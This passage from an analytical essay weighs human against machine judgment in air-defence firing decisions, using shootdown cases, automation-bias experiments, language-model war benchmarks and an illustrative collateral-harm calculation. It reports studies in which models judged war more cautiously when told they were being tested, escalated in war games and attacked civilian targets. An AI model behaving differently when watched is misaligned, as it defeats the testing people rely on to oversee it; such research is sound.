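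Rogers had real control over the decision to fire. No program recommended that he fire, and he chose to wait at 20 miles when he could have fired. His case shows that a person can have such control and still decide badly. The argument that human control is nominal applies better to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew had about a minute to disagree with its software.

Four failures also cannot show how often operators prevent a bad shot. Bode and Watts's argument about time is stronger. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of it on the gunboats. A captain with 9 to 20 seconds, as in the Red Sea, cannot look up a flight schedule, so any understanding of the situation must come before the alarm.

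### Experiments on advice from machines

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is distrusting it without good reason. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using an aircraft identification task. About 9,000 adults took part, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

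Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The advice was wrong about half the time.

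Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while experts know when to doubt it. People were most willing to follow a human described as well tested, but when the adviser was described as still being tested, they preferred the AI.

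These figures measure willingness to change an answer, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. An air defence operator with years of training may have less reason to do so.

In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the survey participants. When the AI advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the survey participants, after adjusting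 for differences such as age and practice scores.

This suggests that over-trust is not a fixed human weakness, which is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better in practice (77% against 52%), and the two surveys took place three years apart. The regression controlled for their scores and AI background, but it could not control for every difference between people who choose West Point and people who do not.

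Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make under-trust far more common than over-trust, but this finding is doubtful. They say the count covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet the cadets' total of 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The AI would have been right in about 258 of those rounds, so 229 rejections would mean the cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten. That is hard to believe of people who scored 77% in practice. In most of the "rejections", the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

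The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% otherwise. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. In the experiment, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. Real operators also depend on someone else's claim about testing, so their trust can be no better founded than that claim.

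None of the participants had a ship to defend, and the easier pictures contained enough information to find the answer. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how people use advice on identity but very little about how they judge intent.

Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Crowe contradicted this in his endorsement of the official report, writing that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. The crew ignored correct height measurements and a correct civil code, but they had no machine identification to reject.

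### When a person's veto helps

Some people argue that putting a person in the loop can make matters worse. Operators get tired and frightened, and they take time that a defender may not have. A very reliable machine can also make them less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The operator may then approve a rare error out of habit, while others assume someone has checked it.

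The value of a veto also depends on how many of the machine's recommendations are wrong. Suppose an operator stops 80% of wrong shots but also 10% of right ones. As in the earlier example, an airliner carries 200 people and a successful attack kills 300. For every 100 times that the software recommends firing, the results are:

| Targets of the 100 recommended shots | Wrong shots stopped | Right shots stopped | Net effect of the veto |
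|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: 95 harmless aircraft, 5 attackers | 76 | 0.5 | About 15,000 lives saved |
| Missile raid: 1 harmless aircraft, 99 attackers | 0.8 | 9.9 | About 2,800 lives lost |

The numbers in this example are invented. The operator is equally skilled in both cases, so whether a human in the loop is safer depends on the situation. The case for a human veto is strong over a civil airway but weak when dozens of missiles are approaching a ship.

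A person who can only veto a shot is also less dangerous than one who can start it. On the Vincennes, the crew labelled Iran Air 655 hostile, wrongly reported that it was descending, and decided to fire. The airliner would probably have survived if firing had required both the captain's order and a program's confirmation that the aircraft was not climbing away from the airfield like an airliner. The same requirement would have blocked a shot at a climbing attacker, so a navy would have to estimate how many such attackers to expect.

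Defenders of human control reply that people notice things nobody thought to program. No list of rules is likely to include an airliner that leaves 27 minutes late and flies over a gun battle its pilots know nothing about. Someone who understood those facts would have seen why it was flying towards the ship and not answering. Some evidence supports this reply. The officer who said "possible COMAIR" and the two men on Sides had noticed that something was wrong with the F-14 label. The lawyer on the carrier Harry S. Truman noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile in 2024, though only after the cruiser Gettysburg had begun firing.

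But the reply holds only if someone who notices is heard in time. When told the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement and turned his attention back to the gunboats. Carlson, on an older ship with less advanced equipment, had come closest to the right answer. According to Cox, he kept it to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his own.

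## Whether situational judgment is something a machine can have

Situational judgment means seeing which facts matter in a particular case, including facts no sensor detects, and acting on them. Carlson, on USS Sides, saw which facts mattered but did not act on them.

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines lack situational judgment and cannot acquire it. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, but situational judgment has parts that researchers could test one at a time.

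### Four abilities to test

| Ability | Air defence example | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which outside facts bear on the case | A sandstorm closes an airport, and airliners leave their airway for another one, passing close to a warship (invented) | Hide the closure among twenty irrelevant messages and see whether the estimated probability of attack falls |
| Noticing that one's own equipment is misleading | The Tor launcher near Tehran showed directions that were wrong by 107 degrees | Rotate the display and see whether the program reports a fault or just labels the tracks |
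| Recognising a case the rules did not foresee | Helios 522 had no hijacker aboard, but no conscious pilot either | Leave the right answer off the list and see whether the program reports that nothing fits |
| Choosing to wait | The authorities in Frankfurt watched a hijacked aircraft for about half an hour before the hijacker agreed to land | Vary the cost of delay and see whether the program waits only when delay is cheap |

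The last test has to include real attackers, because otherwise a program that never fired would get a perfect score. Experienced officers should take all four tests too, because the Tor operator and the crew of Vincennes would probably each have failed at least one.

### The argument that machines lack it

The critics' case has three premises:

1. A good decision to fire requires an understanding of context and purpose.
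2. Software only matches patterns.
3. Matching patterns fails in situations unlike those in the training data.

If all three are true, software will fail in the unusual cases where judgment matters most.

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, argues that robots lack common sense and awareness of what is happening around them, and that nobody can define a civilian precisely enough for a program. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people use machines, argues that instructions never include all the conditions under which they apply, so whoever follows them must fill the gaps from the situation. The US rules of engagement similarly state that no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case.

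The philosopher Peter Asaro argues on different grounds that a person must make the decision to kill and may not delegate it to an automated process. His argument concerns who has the right to decide, so it would still apply to a machine that passed all four tests, whereas test results can count for or against the arguments of Sharkey and Suchman.

There is good evidence for the third premise. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI system's performance can drop sharply outside its training data, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. A program trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They also warn that a system patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire.

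### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue more narrowly in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. According to Georgia Tech's summary, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment about how best to act in line with goals and values, and action.

Setting a firing threshold requires a prediction of how likely it is that an aircraft is attacking and a judgment of how bad a false alarm or a missed attack would be. A program cannot learn from any amount of radar data how many airline passengers a navy should put at risk to protect 50 sailors.

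A commander can decide how much weight to give each possible harm before the ship sails, and a program can then apply those weights. In a familiar case, this leaves little to judge during the engagement. Judgment is needed again when an engagement has a consequence that nobody had weighed, such as the closure of El Paso's airspace after a laser was fired at party balloons. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with a passage in which the Prussian theorist Clausewitz says that a commander who has to rely on talent is working outside any model of war.

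Not all four abilities fall on the human side of this division. Knowing which facts matter and noticing faulty equipment mostly improve the data and the prediction. Whether to wait can be calculated once someone has decided how bad each outcome would be. Only recognising an unforeseen case clearly requires fresh judgment, and even that starts with a prediction that the usual categories do not fit. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a good reason for people to choose the values, but it does not show that a machine must lack situational judgment.

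Prediction and judgment are also harder to separate in practice. According to a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, the line between machine prediction and human judgment will probably blur. On Gettysburg, once the crew had labelled a returning jet as an anti-ship missile, the decision whether to fire left little room for judgment.

### What the law requires

Some defenders of autonomous weapons deny that a machine needs to judge intent. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the laws of war require forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, but not to discover an enemy's hidden intentions. Soldiers who want to surrender must show it, for instance by raising their hands or, if they are flying, by waggling the aircraft's wings. Machines can recognise such signals. The article also relies on the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after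 the Second World War, under which commanders answer only for how they assessed the information reasonably available to them at the time.

This reply is strong when the target is a known type of enemy weapon. It is weaker for an unidentified aircraft that belongs to no declared enemy force, because an American crew must then find a hostile act or hostile intent before firing. The phrase "reasonably available" also sets a demanding standard. Investigators faulted Gettysburg's captain because his ship had several signs that the jets were friendly. A machine held to the same standard would need to find and weigh such signs, which requires the first two abilities in the table.

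The article suggests that a machine should recognise targets about as well as a human combatant in a similar position. That is a fair standard, but nobody has established the human error rate in air defence that a machine would have to match.

The article's best point is that the law mainly regulates how forces use weapons. The same automatic gun could be lawful in the open ocean and unlawful beside a busy airport, and the commander who switches it on is responsible for knowing the difference. This moves much of the judgment to a calmer time, hours or days before an engagement, but it doesn't help if something happens that the commander did not foresee.

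### A machine without fear

In 2005 Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said of military robots, "They're not afraid" (*Warfare*, 2026). The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that this could make them more restrained. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened person would shoot. Arkin also thinks a machine could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected on the Vincennes.

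The threshold formula shows when the lack of fear matters. Suppose an aircraft is either an attacker that threatens only an uncrewed launcher worth $10 million or an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the navy values each life at $10 million. The launcher should then fire only if the probability of attack is above 99.5%. If the attack would kill 300 sailors, the threshold is again 40%, whether or not the machine can feel fear.

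An uncrewed Patriot battery could have let the Tornado pass in 2003 and risked being hit. But its commanders might still have wanted it to fire, since losing the battery would have exposed other people to ballistic missiles.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) recalls an earlier argument that AI systems lack the emotions that shape human judgment about war, "for better and for worse". Besides fear, a person might feel horror at the thought of killing 200 passengers, and hesitate.

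### General knowledge and forecasting

The second premise, that software only matches patterns, describes most track classifiers well. Bhutia and colleagues' program can label an aircraft "suspicious", but it has no input that would show an airport has closed. However, people match patterns too, as the US Navy officers did when they fitted each track to a template. If matching patterns doesn't count as judgment, then much of what experienced officers do isn't judgment either.

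Language models are a harder case for the critics, because their training gives them general knowledge of airports, storms and wars. Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that they can apply such knowledge to new questions. The website Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI programs on events that have not happened yet, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer 2026 result was statistically a tie (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

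These programs could not have memorised the answers, so the claim that software must fail on anything new is too strong. But a new question about car deliveries resembles earlier ones, nobody is trying to deceive the forecaster, and the forecaster can look things up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, argues that language models generally have worse judgment than people because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living. According to the writer, they make up for this with research, doing in half an hour what would take the writer a week.

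A crew with 9 to 20 seconds has little time for research. If a week means 40 hours of work, the writer's comparison implies that a model could do about 13 minutes of a person's research in ten seconds. That would be useful for checking a late airliner against a schedule, if the schedule was already on the ship. It would not reveal an enemy pilot's orders, which are not in any document on board.

### Missing and conflicting reports

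In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models perform when the information is poor. They based 136 scenarios on conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to propose a course of action. Three models then scored the proposals from 0 to 1 against checklists from military law experts.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the information with conflicting reports lowered the score more than removing 40% did, to 0.48.

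The models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. This resembles the scenario fulfillment on the Vincennes, although here there was no frightened crew to explain it. It counts against Arkin's hope that machines would avoid this error.

The scoring may exaggerate the failure. It awards points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own side, so a proposal to wait for better information could score badly even when waiting was right. The three judges were also among the nine models tested. The scenarios cover fighting in cities, mountains, deserts and coastal areas and are described at length. In air defence, the conflicting evidence may be a single item, such as a friendly reply from a track labelled as a missile. A test with one such item would be more informative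 about the second ability.

The researchers also measured how often the models respected the laws of war. With complete information, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed 92% of legal constraints, and the worst, the small model Llama-3.2-3B, obeyed 31%. Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also obeyed more of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that violations mainly come from failing to notice a constraint. That is plausible, but larger models would probably be better at both noticing and obeying constraints anyway. Reasoning at length before answering raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in five models that could do so. These results are from January and February 2026, and newer models may do better.

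Knowledge of the rules is easier to test than situational judgment. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, measuring accuracy and refusals. A model that answers these prompts correctly may still fail to detect that a rule does not fit the aircraft on the screen.

### The same question, different answers

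Language models may lack the consistency of ordinary software. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) turned 151 scenarios about nuclear policy into 9,514 prompts and ran each prompt five times on eight models. The prompts about escalation had five possible answers, from not escalating to using nuclear weapons. All five runs agreed on only 43% of these escalation prompts.

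The answers were less random than this suggests. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on about 44% of prompts. The team also shuffled the options for each run and used a setting that allows random variation, which a developer could reduce. An air defence program could treat disagreement between runs as a reason to abstain, if there were time for several runs.

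Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike most often when advising North Korea. A model in air defence might also judge identical tracks differently depending on the country involved. That isn't necessarily a fault, because base rates differ between countries, but it is hard to know whether the model has adjusted by the right amount.

It is more worrying when a change to the prompt that should be irrelevant alters a model's judgment. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt set five factors to low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling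 the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models without the extra sentence, but civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 models with it. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

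The result matters for anyone who tests firing software, even though starting a war is very different from judging a track and nobody in the experiment was short of time. A model that recognises a test might appear more restrained than it would be in use. Air forces can reduce this risk by running simulated tracks through the ordinary consoles, with nothing in the data to mark them as a test.

### Restraint in war games

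War games give some evidence about whether AI models will choose to wait. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, as Jensen and colleagues summarise them, frontier models led opposing states, and threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. Five older models also escalated in tests by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

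These games are a poor guide to decisions about a single unidentified aircraft, because a national leader may lose influence by backing down, while a crew that holds fire on an airliner loses nothing.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how language models choose targets in 90 simulated crises. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all attacked civilian objects. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

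The rise may reflect a worsening crisis rather than a change in how the models judged it. If the record of earlier violence caused it, it would matter on a warship that has been under attack for hours. A developer could clear the model's record before each new track, but that would also erase any note that the ship's IFF was faulty.

Another option is to write waiting into the rules. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) does this for a language model that guards a simulated checkpoint. If intent is ambiguous, the model must default to defensive monitoring. The rule works only if the model recognises the ambiguity, and Gettysburg's crew did not think its tracks were ambiguous. Another rule forbids lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent, which assumes that sensors can confirm intent.

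### Seconds to decide

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) uses a language model in simulation to assign interceptors to incoming threats, based on their direction, their closing speed and the importance of what they might hit. The model is used only after someone has decided that the tracks are threats, so the study does not test whether it can judge when to fire.

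Li and colleagues timed three small models on a gaming laptop and found that they averaged 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Storing the models' internal numbers less precisely cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, but they still met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. The lower precision also made the models perform worse, with Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance falling from 31% to 7.5%.

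A warship can carry much better computers than a laptop, so these times are not a permanent limit. The harder problem is that longer reasoning improves compliance but takes time, so a captain with 9 seconds may have to choose between a quick answer and a more careful one.

### What AI developers said in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops show every day.

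Amodei did not call this limit permanent. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. He also supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. When a company says its own product is unfit for a use, the claim deserves some weight because the company has a commercial reason to say the opposite. But the statement cites no tests, and the shootdowns show that troops do not always exercise such judgment.

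Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). His reply concerned who should decide and did not address whether the models were reliable.

Researchers who build language models for air operations are also cautious. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) treats the models as support tools that leave control with a person, partly because they can produce plausible falsehoods. In air defence, a model might falsely report that an attacking aircraft has flight clearance.

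OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War also rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) sets limits on use and makes no claim about how reliable the models are. The contract forbids the models to direct such weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. US policy does not always require a person in the loop, so that wording alone could allow the models to direct some weapons independently.

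OpenAI relies on other safeguards to close this gap, including its own staff and a rule that the models run only in the cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that loses contact with its base, but less convincing for an air defence battery, which stays in one place for long periods and may have a network connection.

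## Collateral harm: what happens after the missile is fired

A crew or a program can judge a target correctly and still kill bystanders. On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces in Crimea fired at a practice drone and accidentally hit an airliner, killing 78 people.

Collateral harm, which lawyers call incidental harm, is death, injury or damage to people and things that were not the target. Strictly, this excludes the passengers of an airliner that a crew mistakes for a bomber, because the airliner was the target, but any estimate of the harm from a shot has to include them.

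| How the harm happens | A documented case |
|---|---|
| The crew misjudges the target | Ukraine International Airlines 752, Tehran, 2020: 176 dead |
| The intercept succeeds and debris falls on people | Abu Dhabi, March 2026: two dead |
| The interceptor goes astray and lands | Wyryki, Poland, September 2025: a house badly damaged, nobody hurt |
| The interceptor homes in on another aircraft | Siberia Airlines 1812, Black Sea, 2001: 78 dead |
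| Soldiers fire while another aircraft is passing | Borris, Denmark, September 2025: no damage |
| Authorities close the airspace | El Paso, Texas, February 2026 |
| The shot causes a crisis between states | Przewodów, Poland, November 2022: two dead and fear of a wider war |

### An airliner beyond the target

Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154, was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk at 11,100 metres on an international route over the Black Sea. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, a long-range S-200 missile missed its target drone, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it. American officials thought another missile had already destroyed the drone and that the S-200 had flown on towards the airliner, about 250 kilometres further away.

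At first, officials on both sides said this was impossible. President Vladimir Putin said the weapons in the exercise could not reach the air route, and a Ukrainian defence spokesman said that neither their direction nor their range fitted. Eight days after the crash, the head of the Russian commission of inquiry blamed the warhead of an anti-aircraft missile, as ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* (2001) reported. Ukraine later paid the families $200,000 per victim without accepting legal responsibility. In *Investigation of the Tu-154 crash over the Black Sea* (2002), its public broadcaster, Suspilne, still describes the cause as not legally established. The technical finding is much firmer, because investigators identified the type of missile and its warhead.

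The people running the exercise needed to know about every aircraft the missile could reach if it missed its target. Better identification of the target would not have helped, since it was in fact a drone. A computer can list the aircraft within reach from radar tracks and airliners' broadcast positions, if someone gives it the missile's true range.

### A missile through a roof

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Poland's operational commander ordered fighters to destroy three of them near the village of Wyryki. An F-35 pilot fired a Sidewinder, a short-range missile, which hit the roof of a house and exploded. It damaged two cars and buildings belonging to three families but hurt nobody, according to TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa*.

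An early press account, relayed in UNN's *Rzeczpospolita*, blamed a Polish F-16 and a guidance failure. Prosecutors named the F-35 when they closed the case a year later, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) points out that the public still does not know whether a person or the equipment failed.

The prosecutors found that the shot formally met the definition of the offence of endangering many people's lives. But they decided it was not a crime because the commander and pilots had acted within their legal powers to protect populated areas from the drones. They also called the damage an unavoidable side effect. Outsiders cannot check whether it was unavoidable without knowing what went wrong, or whether the pilot could have fired somewhere else.

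Most of the 17 drones Poland detected that night were decoys that did no damage, according to UNN. If the drones near Wyryki were decoys too, the only warheads over the village were on the missiles the defenders fired. The pilot probably could not have known that, but the possibility of a decoy reduces the expected benefit of a shot without making the missile any less dangerous to the people below.

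### Forty-three shots in Denmark

On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at the Borris range in Jutland fired 43 shots at what they took to be drones. The army later said they had fired at 20:20, after a Norwegian airliner had passed. In October 2026 it corrected the time to between 20:06 and 20:08, when the airliner was flying over the range, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026).

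The army chief, Peter Boysen, acknowledged that the soldiers had fired as the airliner passed but said they had not fired towards it (Grimnes, 2026, *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer*). In its more cautious written statement, the army said only that it could not rule out an overlap (Swissinfo, *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*).

The new time comes from a soldier's video, recorded at 20:06 just before the shots, and a telephone call at 20:07:57, which the army thinks was made after the shots. The army had reached the same conclusion before its first report in November 2025, but that report gave the time as 20:20. Its new report does not explain the change.

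The review followed reporting by the Danish broadcaster TV 2. sUAS News' *'They just shot at a plane'* (2026), which takes its title from a text message, says this evidence suggests that the soldiers may have mistaken the airliner for a drone. The soldiers are certain they fired at drones, but Boysen says only that the objects were probably drones.

There are reasons to doubt sightings from that period. Danish military documents described in Європейська правда's *ЗМІ* (2026) labelled all unusual reports "drone incidents", even when nobody had confirmed a drone. Folketinget's *Talepapir* (2025), a set of speaking notes for a parliamentary hearing, warns that people mistake small aircraft and the lights of wind turbines for drones.

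It is easier to establish whether the soldiers could have hit the airliner than what they saw. The army says the airliner was at 2,100 metres and the ammunition could reach a height of only about 1,900 metres, so the bullets would have fallen about 200 metres short even if the airliner had been directly overhead. The army also says the airliner came no closer than about 2,700 metres, which at that height puts it about 1,700 metres to one side. Swissinfo gives the airliner's height as 2,800 metres, which is inconsistent with the army's closest distance but would make a hit even less likely.

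The geometry supports the army's claim that the airliner was out of reach. But a program that calculated the risk for 20:20 would have found no airliner over the range. With a weapon that could reach farther, safety would have depended on knowing that the airliner was there.

### Debris from a successful intercept

On 26 March 2026 air defences over Abu Dhabi intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile, and the falling debris killed two people and injured three, according to Pavithran, in *UAE*. By then the United Arab Emirates had intercepted 2,213 missiles and drones during the war, and 11 people had died. That is about one death for every 200 interceptions. Some may have died in direct hits, so the rate for debris may be lower. The average also combines interceptions of small drones and large missiles, over both crowded streets and empty desert.

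Letting the missiles through can be far worse. On 6 July 2026, with Ukraine short of Patriot interceptors, every ballistic missile Russia launched at Kyiv struck its target. *Russian missile and drone attack on Ukraine's capital kills at least 11* (AsiaOne, 2026) gave an early death toll, and *Russian strikes kill 20, exposing Ukraine’s air-defense shortage* (Ogirenko and Smilianets, 2026) reported a higher one later that day. These strikes support the US doctrine's presumption that a ballistic missile usually does more damage than its debris, but the comparison is much closer for a drone that may be unarmed.

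### Closed airspace and escalation

Closing airspace delays travellers and can hold up an air ambulance, but it also removes other aircraft from a missile's path. The closure at El Paso came after officers had fired a laser at party balloons. In 2001 a closure covering the full range of the S-200 would have protected flight 1812, but it would have disrupted traffic over much of the Black Sea.

A stray interceptor can also cause an international crisis. On 15 November 2022 a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Early reports blamed Russia, which raised the possibility of a Russian attack on a NATO country. Polish and NATO leaders soon said the missile was probably from Ukrainian air defence. Polish prosecutors opened an investigation six days after the explosion, according to a parliamentary answer by Myrcha (2024), a state secretary in the justice ministry.

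### An estimate for one drone

Suppose a drone is crossing a town at night, heading towards open fields and then a fuel depot. The crew can fire now, wait until the drone is over the fields, or let it go. An airliner with 150 people aboard is further along the line of fire. The figures are invented, but the method works with real ones.

A program estimates the deaths from debris by multiplying the area in which the wreckage would kill, the number of people per square kilometre, and the share of them without shelter. If the area is 500 square metres and the town has 4,000 people per square kilometre, an average of two people are in that area. If one in ten has no shelter, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. Over fields with 20 people per square kilometre, the expected number is 0.001.

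| Input | Over the town | Over the fields | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the drone | 90% | 70%, because there is less time | Computer, from test firings |
| Deaths from debris if the shot succeeds | 0.2 | 0.001 | Computer, from maps and models of falling wreckage |
| Chance that a missile that misses lands and explodes | 50% | 50% | Computer, if the manufacturer has test data |
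| Deaths if it does | 1 | 0.005 | Computer, roughly |
| Chance that the missile hits the airliner | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Guess |
| Chance that the "drone" is a light aircraft with three people aboard | 2% | 2% | Guess |
| Chance that it will attack the depot if nobody stops it | 20% | 20% | Guess |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 5 | 5 | Computer, if someone knows the target |

Multiplying the chance of each outcome by the number of people it would kill gives:

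| Expected deaths | Fire now | Fire over the fields | Do not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Missile that misses and lands | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Airliner | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
| People in a misjudged light aircraft | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Attack on the depot | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.0 |

Waiting is slightly better here, because the lower risk to the town outweighs the greater chance of missing the drone. But the best choice depends on the chance of an attack, which is a guess. If that chance is below about 1.7%, the crew should not fire. Between 1.7% and 24%, it should wait until the drone is over the fields, and above 24% it should fire over the town.

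The result also depends on the other guesses. If the chance of hitting the airliner is 1 in 1,000, the crew should hold fire unless the chance of an attack is above 5.5%. Flight 1812 proves that such an accident can happen, but one case is little help in estimating how often. If half of all attackers would strike the town before reaching the fields, killing the same number of people, waiting would lead to about 0.7 expected deaths and firing at once would be better.

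Errors in the physical model can also change the answer. Doubling the estimated deaths from debris over the town raises the crew's threshold for firing at once from 24% to 42%. Engineers can check a debris model against real wreckage, but they have no similar way to check the 20% chance that this particular drone will attack.

The totals leave out closed airspace and escalation, because there is no agreed way to convert a diplomatic crisis into deaths. They also treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 150 people as equivalent to a 1.5% chance of killing one, though a government might reasonably care more about avoiding the larger disaster. The German constitutional court's 2006 ruling forbids this kind of calculation for a hijacked airliner.

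### Proportionality in a single attack

In an armed conflict, commanders must also follow a legal rule called proportionality in attack. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary "in offence or in defence", so the rule can apply to air defence as well as bombing.

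The rule concerns what a commander expects beforehand, so a reckless shot over a crowded town can be unlawful even if the debris falls in a park. The harm to be weighed includes harm to civilians and their property but not to soldiers. Saving the lives of the 50 sailors in the warship example therefore counts as part of the advantage of firing.

"Excessive" does not mean "greater", and the protocol does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths, as in the drone calculation, is sometimes stricter than the protocol requires, because a commander could lawfully choose an option with a somewhat higher expected total if the military advantage were large enough.

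The Polish prosecutors at Wyryki relied on Polish border law and the constitution rather than this rule, according to TVN24. That suits a country that was not itself at war. The legal situation therefore partly determines whether an air defence crew must make the proportionality comparison, and a program would need to be given that information before it started calculating.

### Whether a computer can make the comparison

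A computer can estimate much of the expected harm. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, describes AI models that predict blast radius, civilian casualties and building damage, and others that map civilians' locations in real time. Such models could improve on the single population figure in the drone example, for instance by accounting for a stadium crowd at a football match.

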